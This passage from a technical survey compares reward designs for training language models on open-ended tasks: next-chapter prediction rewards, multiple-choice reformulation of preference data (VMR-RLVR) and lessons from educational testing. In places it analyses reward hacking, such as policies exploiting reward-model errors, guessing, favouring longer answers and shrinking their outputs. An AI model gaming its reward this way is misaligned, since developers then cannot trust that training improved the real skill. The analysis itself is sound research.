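They also tracked the policy's accuracy during training on 2,048 of the high-entropy tokens that RPT's filter selects. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55%, while accuracy without it stayed near 48%, so reasoning eventually added about 7 points. Meanwhile, the reasoning grew shorter and settled into a few templates that mostly completed the nearby text. Preventing this kept the outputs longer and more varied but made the final results slightly worse.

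This is strong evidence against RPT and RLPT as ways to learn mathematics from written solutions. It's weaker evidence about prediction rewards in general, because the study used only mathematics text and a single mixing ratio, and didn't test RLP. It provides no evidence about writing. Another 2026 study, *LoopRPT*, adapts RPT to models that repeat part of their computation before each prediction. It reports gains in coding and logic as well, but it used small models and, like the first study, trained them mainly on competition mathematics.

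### Predicting the next chapter of a story

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use a prediction reward for story generation, a task with no obvious check. They collected 30 books published in or after 2024, so that the models would be unlikely to have memorized them, and trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books.

For each chapter, the policy receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, descriptions of the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to be planned. It reasons and then writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how much the plan helps predict the real chapter.

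The measure is *perplexity*, which is lower when the text is easier to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The improvement from plan $a$, given story information $x$ and real chapter $y$, is

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

A plan that lowers the perplexity from 10 to 9.85 gives $I = 1.5$. The reward is 0 if $I$ is below 0.05, 0.5 if it is at least 0.05 but below 1, 0.9 if it is at least 1 but below 2, and 1 otherwise. Before training, the average improvement was −0.06, so the policy's plans did not help.

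For the evaluation, the frozen model wrote chapters from the plans, and people who worked in creative writing compared pairs of chapters. Each entry is the estimated chance that they would prefer the chapter based on the trained policy's plan.

| Compared with a chapter written from | Overall | Creativity | Language | Plot | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
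| The untrained policy's plan | 64.7% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 61.5% |

The trained policy also beat a model that had learned to write the chapters directly, 90% to 10%, but that model often repeated itself because it had so few books to learn from.

Only the comparison with the untrained policy's plans isolates the effect of the reward, and its result is uncertain. Each comparison used only 20 pairs of chapters. The 64.7% figure matches 11 wins in 17 untied pairs, and if readers had no preference, a result at least that high would occur about one time in six. With a smaller policy of 3 billion parameters, readers preferred the untrained policy's chapters for creativity and language.

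### Does predicting a text teach what makes it good?

Gurung and Lapata assume that making the real next chapter more likely also makes the generated chapters better. They tested whether the plan that increased this likelihood more also led to the chapter readers preferred. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The reward therefore carries some information about quality but doesn't capture most of what readers respond to.

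There is good reason to expect some connection, because writers choose their words for a purpose, and predicting those words can require understanding that purpose. For example, it helps to know what remains to be proved when predicting the next line of a proof.

But the reward measures similarity to one particular text. Suppose one plan follows the author's plot closely and lowers the perplexity from 10 to 9.7, which earns the full reward. Another plan contains a more interesting twist that the author didn't think of. It raises the perplexity to 10.1 and earns nothing, even if every reader would prefer it. The same specification error arises when a request for advice has a single reference answer. It's especially serious for fiction, where a good chapter may be good partly because it surprises readers.

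A plan also earns as much reward for helping to predict a dull chapter as for helping to predict a brilliant one, so any preference for good writing has to come from the choice of books. Gurung and Lapata found that readers almost always preferred the real chapters to generated ones, so the method may have helped because it made the model's writing more like the real chapters. If a model already wrote better than its training texts, the same reward would make its writing worse. The clearest test would be to train one policy on admired books and another on poor ones that are equally easy to predict, but none of these studies did this.

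In later work on stories, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) keeps next-chapter prediction but modifies the reward, which it calls Contrastive Improvement. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) drops prediction. Its policy adds a chapter to a story written entirely by a model, so there is no real next chapter to compare with, and language-model judges score the result.

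## Recasting open-ended tasks as multiple choice

A next-chapter reward favours plans that lead to the author's own text, even when readers would prefer another chapter. Developers already collect many datasets of human preferences to train reward models. Each item holds a prompt and two responses, the one people preferred (the *chosen* response) and the other (the *rejected* response). A program can turn the item into the question "Which of these two responses is better?" and check the answer against the recorded preference.

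### From a preference to a question

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, developed this conversion at the Chinese company Baidu and called it VMR-RLVR. It has three steps:

1. A program takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and shows the two responses in random order, as A and B.
2. The policy reads the prompt and both responses, reasons about them and ends with a letter.
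3. The reward is 1 if the letter belongs to the chosen response and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.

In one example, the question is how to make a cup of herbal tea. Response A recommends a saucepan, ten minutes of steeping and a sieve. Response B recommends a teapot or an infuser, five to ten minutes of steeping, and honey if desired. The policy's reasoning wavered and then favored A because it kept to the task, but its final answer was B. If the stored answer was B, the reward would have reinforced an argument for A.

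Comparing two letters leaves almost no room for verifier error, but the stored answer is an earlier judgment, and another reader could reasonably prefer the other tea recipe. Random disagreements, like random verifier errors, mostly weaken the signal. A habit the judges share, such as favouring longer responses, is more harmful because the policy learns it from the labels. This is a specification error, which an exact check can't detect.

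Converting an open-ended task to multiple choice makes reward hacking harder, because the policy only chooses between two fixed texts and can't write text that fools a scorer. For the same reason, the policy gets no feedback on its own writing.

### What the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues made about 20,000 questions from three preference datasets and dropped those that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. Their main policy was a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They compared VMR-RLVR with reinforcement learning using a reward model and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same pairs to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

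They tested the models on seven benchmarks. Language models score the five that cover general requests and creative writing, and programs score the two that test whether a model follows precise instructions. The last two columns show each group's average.

| Training of the 14B model | All seven | Five scored by language models | Two scored by programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.66 | 16.59 | 72.84 |
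| DPO on the preference pairs | 33.77 | 18.01 | 73.18 |
| Reward model, general prompts | 37.47 | 22.51 | 74.86 |
| VMR-RLVR | 40.76 | 26.60 | 76.18 |

VMR-RLVR beat the reward model by an average of 3.29 points. Almost half of this lead came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where it scored 39.41 to the reward model's 28.78. The averages also mix different scales, since one benchmark is scored out of ten.

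Language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Zhang and colleagues found that VMR-RLVR's responses were about as long as those of the model trained with the reward model, so length probably doesn't explain the lead. But the judges may share other biases with the preference labels, and no humans rated the outputs.

The results for an 8-billion-parameter model make judge bias a less likely explanation. The model trained with VMR-RLVR scored 2.30 points higher than the one trained with the reward model (31.29 to 28.99), and most of this lead came from the two benchmarks scored by programs. But part of the lead exists because training with the reward model lowered one of those scores from 71.58 to 64.22.

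A third model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had no built-in reasoning. It gained only 0.50 points over the reward model (38.42 versus 37.92) and did worse on three of the seven benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a policy that already reasons well, which is plausible but rests on one model. They evaluated each model four times, which reduces random variation from testing but not from training.

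### Very short responses and the repair

When Zhang and colleagues first trained on the multiple-choice questions alone, the policy's responses became very short. A single letter earns full marks, so longer responses gain no extra reward. The training therefore never exercises the ability to write long answers, which the target task requires.

The lengths they plot come from the training runs, where a short answer is appropriate, so the plot doesn't show how much shorter the model's stories or advice became. They report that reasoning on open-ended tasks improved substantially in these runs, but give no benchmark scores for a model trained on choices alone.

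Their repair was to add a reward model for a small number of ordinary prompts. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(y, y^*)\,] + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,R(x, y)\,]$$

where $V$ is 1 if the policy picks the chosen response, and $R$ is the reward model's score for a response that the policy writes itself. The second average covers a 5% sample of the general prompts, or about 1,000 of them.

This small addition greatly affects the results. Two of the runs used the same multiple-choice questions and differed only in the source of the prompts for the reward model.

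| Source of the prompts for the reward model | Reward model alone, all prompts | Multiple choice plus reward model on 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The preference data | 33.85 | 35.60 |
| General prompts | 37.47 | 40.76 |

Changing the source of the 5% sample raised VMR-RLVR's average by 5.16 points, which is more than its lead over the reward model in either row. So the 40.76 doesn't come from multiple choice alone. The comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of multiple choice either, because the DPO run had no reward model and no general prompts.

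The multiple-choice questions probably helped, since the reward model scored lower even with all the general prompts. But using a reward model on a small sample of prompts might also work better than using it on all of them, because the policy has less incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run with only the 5% sample, which would help to separate these explanations.

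### Guessing

A policy can pick the right letter without knowing why it is right. Suppose that it knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $n$ options on the rest. Its average reward is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

A policy that knows 40% of the answers scores as follows.

| Number of options | Average reward | Share of rewarded answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
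| 2 | 0.70 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 13% |
| No options, exact short answer | 0.40 | 0% |

Exam boards face the same problem with human test-takers, and some correct the marks for guessing. In reinforcement learning, guessing affects what the policy learns as well as its score. If a policy can't answer a short-answer question, all 16 of its outputs earn 0 and GRPO changes nothing. If it guesses on a two-option question, about eight outputs earn the reward, and GRPO reinforces their reasoning even though they were right by luck. These random updates tend to cancel out over many questions. But a quick guess earns as much on average as careful reasoning that doesn't help find the answer, so the reward gives the policy little incentive to keep reasoning.

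VMR-RLVR's 85% filter doesn't remove such questions, because blind guessing between two options succeeds only about half the time.

Elimination is another shortcut. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that a policy picks the right option despite faulty reasoning as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of blind guessing and $s$ is the policy's tendency to favour the right option for other reasons, for example because the others are obviously wrong. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = 0.4$, the chance is 0.45 with two options and 0.25 with ten. More options reduce blind guessing, but reducing $s$ requires better wrong options, or *distractors*.

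They then measured how often a response earned the reward despite faulty reasoning. The rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. If all these cases had been blind guesses, the rate with ten options would have been a fifth of the rate with two, or about 5%. The higher observed rate suggests that elimination or partial knowledge explains some of the cases.

Distractor quality clearly affected training. Guo and colleagues trained two small models on two-option questions and tested them on questions with ten options. Qwen2-7B scored 46.98% when trained with the distractors it chose most often, and 39.87% when trained with those it chose least often. In the second case, it also learned to write shorter outputs.

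They therefore developed a procedure that repeatedly replaces the weakest wrong option with one that fools the model more often. On five medical tests, Qwen2-7B averaged 42.62% after training on the improved questions, compared with 40.89% for the original questions and 40.83% for the original questions without options. So removing the options, as Aggarwal and colleagues recommend, isn't always the best remedy.

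This remedy can make labels less reliable on open-ended tasks. In a medical exam, a strong distractor is still wrong, with occasional exceptions such as "thiamine" offered as a wrong option when the right one is "vitamin B1". The procedure has to check for these equivalents, which it generated for 4.44% of a sample of questions. In writing or advice, the most tempting rejected response may be just as good as the chosen one, and an equivalence check can't determine which of two good essays is better.

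Policies also adapt to the number of options they are trained on. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.61% on ten-option questions after training on ten options, but 52.44% after training on two. Accuracy was generally best when training and testing used the same number. This raises a concern for VMR-RLVR, because open-ended tasks such as writing a story have no options.

### Multiple choice from ordinary text

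Besides preference data, multiple-choice questions can come from texts that have no checkable answer. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses texts such as mathematical proofs, textbook explanations and programming solutions without tests. GPT-5 removes several important steps from each text and writes wrong alternatives in a similar style. The policy has to choose the passage that fills the gap.

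Like next-sentence prediction, this method takes the answer from the text itself, but the model chooses from fixed options, so no judge has to compare two differently worded passages. It depends on the alternatives being wrong, which is easier to ensure for a step in a proof than for a sentence in a story, where several continuations might fit.

Too few options again made the task too easy. With three options, a heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine options, it answered more than 70% of the mathematics questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Without options, it scored zero on more than 83% of them, largely because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap.

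Lu and colleagues generated over 700,000 questions and added them to the training of Qwen3-4B, whose scores had stopped improving on existing checkable tasks.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 steps on existing tasks | 71.65 | 53.46 | 64.39 |
| 156 more steps on the same tasks | 70.36 | 53.89 | 62.87 |
| 270 more steps with the new questions added | 73.83 | 55.70 | 66.79 |

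The mathematics and coding tests require the model to write its own answers, so the gains extended beyond multiple choice. But the run with the new questions was longer, and it still included the existing tasks, in which the model writes full solutions. Lu and colleagues also didn't compare their method with ordinary training on the same texts, a method that beat prediction rewards in experiments by Tang and colleagues.

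### Recognising a good response and producing one

VMR-RLVR trains a policy to recognise the better of two responses, but the target task is to produce a good one. The two skills can differ, just as many people can hear that a singer is out of tune but can't sing in tune themselves.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measures the gap between recognising and producing good answers by having a model write several answers to a question and pick the one it considers best. If the picks are better than its average answer, the model can recognise quality that it doesn't reliably produce. *UQ* (2025) reports that across a series of increasingly capable OpenAI models, accuracy at judging answers to hard questions rose faster than accuracy at answering them. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), models can also prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without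 being able to match them.

Recognizing a good answer isn't always easier than generating one, though. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model was better than people at generating answers but worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

VMR-RLVR depends on a further claim, that training recognition also improves production. The best evidence for it comes from programming. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, had a model write 64 programs for each of about 10,000 problems and ran them to see which were correct. They then showed the model groups of four programs, with at least one right and one wrong, and trained it to rank them. The reward is

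$$\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct program ranks above the incorrect one}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect program}}$$

If the model ranks two correct and two incorrect programs in the order correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect, it places the correct program higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs and earns a reward of 0.75. The model received no reward for writing programs.

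Even so, the model became better at writing programs. The share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved on its first attempt rose from 65.4% to 68.5%. Three other models improved by 1.4 to 3.3 points. In a separate comparison, training on ranking reached 68.3%, slightly better than the 67.1% from rewarding the model directly for correct programs.

Two further experiments show that the gain depends on how the model learns to judge:

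- **Imitating correct rankings didn't help production.** When the model learned from a stronger model's rankings instead of by reinforcement learning, it ranked programs better but still solved 65.4% of the problems.
- **Picking only the best program helped less.** When the reward depended only on the program in first place, the model's share of solved problems stayed at around 65% to 66%.

The second result may matter for VMR-RLVR, which also rewards a single pick. With two options, picking one is the same as ranking both, but each question provides only one comparison, while a group of four programs provides three or four.

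*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses a similar method for reasoning problems. The model earns a reward for correctly judging whether a proposed solution to a problem is right. As the title indicates, this training also improved the model's reasoning.

These experiments differ from VMR-RLVR in two ways. Their labels record whether an answer is correct, while VMR-RLVR's labels record which answer somebody preferred. Their candidate answers also come from the model itself, so it learns to spot mistakes that it actually makes. VMR-RLVR takes its chosen and rejected responses from existing datasets.

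The link between solving and judging also varies with what the model judges. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examined models trained with verifiable rewards on several kinds of task. Models that solved more problems tended to be better at judging their own final answers (correlation 0.63) but worse at judging when they saw the full reasoning (−0.53). These correlations don't establish which skill affects the other, but the negative one makes it hard to treat solving and judging as one skill.

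For creative writing, the evidence is less encouraging. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' stories more predictable but barely changed which stories they preferred as judges. When asked which of two stories was better, the small models in the study picked the one that answered the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, where 50% is chance. When asked which story was more creative, most of the trained judges chose by position, and one chose a scrambled text over the intact one 60% of the time. The judges also chose longer stories more often after training. A policy with this length bias could earn much of its multiple-choice reward by picking the longer story if the human labellers also tended to prefer longer stories.

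## What educational testing found about multiple-choice and written answers

Examiners have compared multiple-choice and written answers for about a century. The US Army gave recruits multiple-choice tests during the First World War, and the SAT, an American college entrance exam, used the format from its start in 1926. Machines could soon mark such tests exactly, whereas essays needed paid readers. Examiners therefore wanted to know whether the cheaper multiple-choice scores could replace essay scores, much as a developer wants to know whether a proxy task can replace a target task.

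A multiple-choice question has a *stem*, which poses the question, and several options. The wrong options are called *distractors*. If the stem is "What is the capital of Australia?", Sydney and Melbourne would be good distractors. A *constructed response* is an answer the test-taker produces instead of picking from a list. Bennett's *On the Meanings of Constructed Response* (1991) applies the term to everything from slightly modified multiple choice to realistic work tasks.

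### Why written answers give noisy scores

In 1961, Paul Diederich and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American exam developer, had 53 distinguished readers rate 300 student papers without giving them any criteria. The readers agreed poorly. The researchers analyzed who agreed with whom and found groups with different standards, including one that valued ideas and one that valued mechanics such as grammar. In a later ETS study, readers first discussed sample papers and then gave each essay a quick overall score from 1 to 3. This method improved agreement and became common in large exams.

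Detailed marking schemes reduce disagreement between examiners but don't eliminate it. Hift (2014) reviews the evidence on medical exams in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* and argues for multiple choice. He cites a final-year exam that several examiners marked in parallel. Their scores differed significantly on half of the questions, by enough to affect who would fail.

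Even perfect marking would leave a second source of noise. An essay takes so long that an exam can include only a few, and a student may happen to know those topics well or badly. Testers measure this with *reliability*, which is roughly the correlation between scores on two equivalent tests. If a single question has reliability $\rho$, a test of $n$ such questions has reliability

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

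Suppose that a multiple-choice question takes one minute and has a reliability of 0.05, while an essay takes 50 minutes and has a reliability of 0.20. An hour-long test of 60 multiple-choice questions would have a reliability of 0.76. Matching that with essays would take 13 of them, or almost 11 hours.

Those numbers are invented, but researchers have found similar differences in real exams. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, analysed the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in chemistry and United States history, which American students take for college credit. The written sections added little information to the multiple-choice sections. According to Hift, they found that an essay provided as much information as four to eight multiple-choice questions, but less than a tenth as much per minute. Marking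 the written answers cost about 300 times as much.

Wainer and Thissen (1993), in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*, estimate that written tests generally take 4 to 40 times as long as multiple-choice tests to reach the same reliability. They argue that an accurate measure of something slightly different from the intended skill can be more useful than a poor measure of the skill itself. Adding essays to a multiple-choice exam can make the total score less reliable, because the noisier essay scores count towards it.

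Examiners have tried to make written answers easier to mark by replacing essays with series of short, tightly specified questions. Hift reports that in one carefully prepared set of medical exams, more than half of the multiple-choice questions required something beyond recall, such as analysing a case, but only a quarter of the short written ones did. Earlier research had also found that questions about facts displaced questions about reasoning as the number of written questions grew. Converting open-ended tasks for reinforcement learning involves the same trade-off between making answers easy to check and testing reasoning.

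### How closely the two scores agree

Rodriguez combined the available correlations between multiple-choice and written scores in a 2003 meta-analysis. According to Hift, the average correlation was 0.92 over 21 comparisons in which both versions of the test had the same question stems, and 0.85 over 35 comparisons in which the stems differed.

These figures are higher than the correlations between the scores that students actually receive. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, give Rodriguez's uncorrected average as 0.67. Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them, so he divided each correlation by a measure of that error:

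$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{choice}}\;\rho_{\text{written}}}}$$

If the multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.80 and the written test 0.65, correcting an observed correlation of 0.67 for unreliability raises it to 0.93. The corrected figure estimates how closely the underlying abilities agree, while the observed correlation shows how well a single multiple-choice score predicts a single written score.

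Breuer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 102 studies and also found an average correlation of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.76). Students scored higher on multiple choice by 0.65 standard deviations on average. The gap was 0.52 when the question stems were the same and 0.88 when they differed. It was 1.51 for true-or-false questions, based on only five results, and 0.60 for questions with four or five options. The gap for questions with six to ten options was not clearly different from the gap for those with four or five. Statistical checks also suggested that the published studies may not be a fair sample of all the studies done.

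How closely the formats agree also depends on the subject. Hift cites an analysis of American high school exams in which the correlation between formats was 0.94 for algebra and biology, 0.83 for US government and 0.74 for English. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) gave 199 eighth-grade students the same mathematical and verbal questions in different formats. The formats seemed to measure the same ability in mathematics but not in verbal comprehension.

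Other researchers have used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate abilities are needed to explain a set of scores. In *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990) found that a single ability best explained scores on the multiple-choice and written parts of the AP computer science exam. In *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) concluded that the written parts of the computer science and chemistry exams mostly measured the same thing as the multiple-choice parts. In *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016) still called the evidence on exams that mix the two formats equivocal.

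*Construction Versus Choice in Cognitive Measurement*, a 1993 volume edited by Ward and Bennett, includes both of the opposing cases. Traub, taking the statistical approach, reviewed nine studies and cautiously concluded that the formats measured similar abilities in reading comprehension and quantitative subjects but slightly different ones in writing and word knowledge, though he thought the studies were too few to settle the matter. Bennett gives reasons for preferring constructed responses even where the scores agree. Such responses generally resemble academic and professional work more closely, reveal more about how a person's knowledge fits together, and in some cases put women at less of a disadvantage.

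*Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* also offers statistical evidence that written answers contain useful information that multiple-choice answers miss. It uses several years of results from introductory economics courses at a university and separates each student's written score into a part that the multiple-choice score predicts and a remainder. Students with a higher remainder did better on the next economics exam and in their other courses.

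This doesn't prove that the formats measure different abilities, because multiple-choice scores contain random error, and a second measure of the same ability would also improve the prediction. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) compared the formats in two large international tests, one of reading and one of mathematics. Scores on both formats correlated at about 0.5 with German pupils' school grades, and the correlations for the two formats differed by at most 0.02.

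The evidence that multiple-choice tests can rank students nearly as well as written answers is strong in mathematics and science but weaker in languages. This matters for reinforcement learning because most open-ended target tasks, such as reports, advice and stories, are more like English essays than algebra problems.

### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Testers call the ability that a test should measure its *construct*. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, distinguished two ways in which a score can misrepresent it:

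- ***Construct underrepresentation*** means that the test leaves out part of the ability. A multiple-choice grammar test used to measure writing does not ask students to organise an argument.
- ***Construct-irrelevant variance*** means that the scores also depend on something else. On the same grammar test, a student may gain marks by noticing that the longest option is usually right.

Written tests have the second problem as well. The American Educational Research Association's summary *How Test Format May Influence Gender Achievement Gaps on State Standardized Tests* gives the example of handwriting, which has nothing to do with mathematics but may affect the marks for a written answer. It adds that students can also perform differently on the two formats for a legitimate reason, such as when the multiple-choice questions test addition and the written ones test problem solving.

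More accurate marking would not remove either of Messick's problems, because both are specification errors. Underrepresentation can be reduced by asking more kinds of question, and irrelevant variance by writing questions that can't be answered using the shortcut. VMR-RLVR's two-option questions are vulnerable to both problems, since they require no writing and may reward a preference for longer responses.

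Leaving out a skill does limited harm when a test only ranks students. If students who argue well also tend to know their grammar, a grammar test will rank them about right on argument. Training, however, changes the skills. An omitted skill may stay the same while the score rises, or it may get worse, as when the VMR-RLVR policy's responses became very short.

### The correction for guessing

Guessing is a source of irrelevant variance that examiners can partly remove with arithmetic. If a test-taker gets $R$ questions right and $W$ wrong, and each question has $N$ options, the corrected score is

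$$R - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Suppose a student takes a test of 100 five-option questions, knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 at random. On average, 8 guesses are right and 32 are wrong, so the raw score is 68. Subtracting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer gives a corrected score of 68 − 32/4 = 60, the number of answers the student knew. A blind guess adds nothing to the corrected score on average, because it gains 1 mark a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a mark the rest of the time.

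The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A student who can rule out two of the five options has a one-in-three chance, so a guess is worth

$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{6}$$

of a mark on average. A cautious student who leaves such questions blank therefore loses marks to a bolder student with the same knowledge. Breuer and colleagues cite studies in which people with a greater taste for risk guessed more, and in which men guessed more often while women left more questions unanswered. The correction can thus replace one kind of irrelevant variance with another.

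A developer can use the same formula to estimate the share of answers that a policy knows, by dividing its corrected score by the number of questions. This assumes that the policy guesses blindly on the rest.

Using the correction as a training reward has no effect on its own. It would pay 1 for a right answer and −1/(N−1) for a wrong one. If $r$ is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

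$$r' = \frac{N}{N-1}\,r - \frac{1}{N-1}$$

GRPO's relative scoring cancels the shift and the change of scale, so a lucky guess gets the same reinforcement as it would without the penalty. The penalty matters when the policy can also abstain for a reward of 0, because it then determines how confident the policy should be before answering.

Changing the questions works better. An examiner can add options, or allow any number of them to be correct and require the test-taker to mark exactly the right set. Breuer and colleagues note that with five options, the second change cuts the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 3.1%. A program can check a set of letters as exactly as a single letter.

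### Tests change what schools teach

Frederiksen (1981), in *The Real Test Bias*, a report that he developed into a well-known journal article in 1984, argued that the main harm of multiple-choice tests is that they give schools a reason to neglect whatever the tests don't measure. When officials judge schools by test results, schools try to raise those results, and multiple-choice tests had largely replaced written ones because they were cheap.

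Frederiksen accepted that format makes little difference in tests of basic skills, but he thought it mattered for complex problem solving. His argument is compatible with high correlations between formats, because a multiple-choice test could rank students well when a school system adopts it and still shift teaching away from problem solving over the following years. He suggested that schools could justify the cost of written tests by also using them for practice and feedback.

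Test scores in Kentucky later rose without a matching rise in the underlying ability. In the early 1990s, the state began rewarding or penalizing schools based on a new test. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared the results with those of a national test that had no consequences for schools. Over two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on the national one. The state test relied mainly on written answers, so multiple choice can't be the cause. The schools had probably prepared pupils for the state test's content and style.

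By the late 1980s, there were also reports of American teachers coaching pupils with copies of supposedly secure exams, and of staff changing wrong answers to correct ones. This cheating resembles reward hacking, whereas the Kentucky gains may have come from honest preparation.

Evidence on how exam format affects students' study habits is mixed. Hift cites some studies in which students memorised more for multiple-choice exams and sought deeper understanding for written ones, and others that found no difference. In a 1971 experiment, students who expected an essay exam prepared no differently from the rest and did no better. Students seem to respond mainly to what they think an exam demands, and they often misjudge what the examiner intended.

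### What test-takers learn from the options

A test can also teach the person taking it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) describe some indirect ways this happens. For example, frequent tests encourage students to spread out their studying and show them what they haven't yet mastered.

Multiple-choice tests can also teach students wrong answers, because most of the options they read are false. In *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, Roediger and Marsh (2005) gave students a multiple-choice test on factual questions and later a short-answer test with a warning not to guess. The first test helped students recall correct answers, but it also led them to give some of its false options as answers. The more false options they had read, the smaller the benefit and the more often they repeated one.

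In *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges*, Little and colleagues (2012) wrote distractors plausible enough that students had to remember why each one was wrong. For example, a student asked whether Uranus, Venus or Saturn rotates on its side may reject Venus by recalling that it rotates backwards, and so practise a fact about Venus as well. In two experiments, practice with such questions improved students' later recall of both the tested facts and facts about the wrong options, while short-answer practice helped only with the tested facts. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that a policy learns more from questions with tempting distractors.

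In Kang (2007), students read short scientific articles, practised with either multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and took a final test three days later that included both kinds. Without feedback on their practice answers, students who had practised with multiple choice did better. When students received the correct answers, the more demanding short-answer practice gave the best results.

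These results apply only partly to language models. GRPO changes the probability of the text that the policy writes, and the options are part of the prompt, so a policy is less likely than a student to absorb a distractor just by reading it. It could still absorb one if the stored answer is wrong, because training would then reward it for arguing for a false option. The reward also differs from the corrections in Kang's experiment because it indicates only that an answer was wrong, without giving the right answer or an explanation.

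### Ranking students and training a model

Hift argues for multiple choice only in exams that judge what students have already learned, and leaves open whether his argument holds for tests meant to help them learn. Reinforcement learning uses tests to help a model learn, so the high correlations between formats are weaker evidence for using multiple choice there.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that a student's scores are

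$$\text{choice} = k + t, \qquad \text{written} = k + w$$

where $k$ is knowledge of the subject, $t$ is skill at multiple-choice tests and $w$ is skill at writing. Let the three vary independently between students, with a variance of 9 for $k$ and 1 for each of the others. The correlation between the two scores is 9/10 = 0.9, because students differ mainly in knowledge.

Now suppose a course raises every student's $t$ by 3 points and changes nothing else. The average multiple-choice score rises by almost one standard deviation, and the average written score stays the same. The correlation between the two is still 0.9, since adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't affect it. A developer who rechecked the correlation after training would therefore see nothing wrong, and would have to check the written scores to find that the course hadn't improved them.

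If the course had raised $k$ instead, both scores would have gone up. The correlation can't be used to predict whether a given kind of training will raise knowledge or test-taking skill. Reinforcement learning raises whatever increases the reward, and test-taking skill may be quicker to acquire than knowledge.

On the AP exams that Lukhele and colleagues studied, students could choose which of the written questions to answer. Scoring students only on which questions they picked gave almost as much information about their ability as scoring their answers, evidently because stronger students tended to pick different questions from weaker ones. This measure works for ranking students but would fail as a training reward, because a school could raise scores by teaching everyone to pick the stronger students' questions, without anybody learning any chemistry or history.

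Wainer and Thissen's advice to prefer an accurate measure of slightly the wrong thing also applies less to training. An exam measures each student only once or a few times, so random error can badly distort the ranking, while a small mismatch with the intended ability changes it only slightly. Training over thousands of questions cancels much of the random error but not the mismatch. A noisy judge of real reports may therefore be better for training a policy than a perfect check of something else, as long as the policy can't exploit the judge's errors.

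Students write essays, emails and notes throughout their education, whatever format their exams use, so a multiple-choice exam can rely on this practice to maintain the link between knowing and writing. A policy in a long run of multiple-choice training gets no such practice unless the developer mixes in other tasks, so it may lack the writing skills that students bring to an exam.

Hift cites studies in which the stem, the part of a question that comes before the answer options, mattered more than the response format. When questions described a case in detail and covered the same material, scores were almost the same in either format. When questions covered different content, scores correlated poorly even in the same format. One of his examples describes a young woman with nosebleeds, a rash and a very low platelet count, and asks which of five treatments she needs most urgently. All five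 are reasonable treatments for patients with similar symptoms, so a test-taker has to work out the diagnosis before choosing. A developer training a model to give medical advice would probably gain more by writing questions like this one than by removing the options from a question about a single fact.

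## Generating tests from a specification

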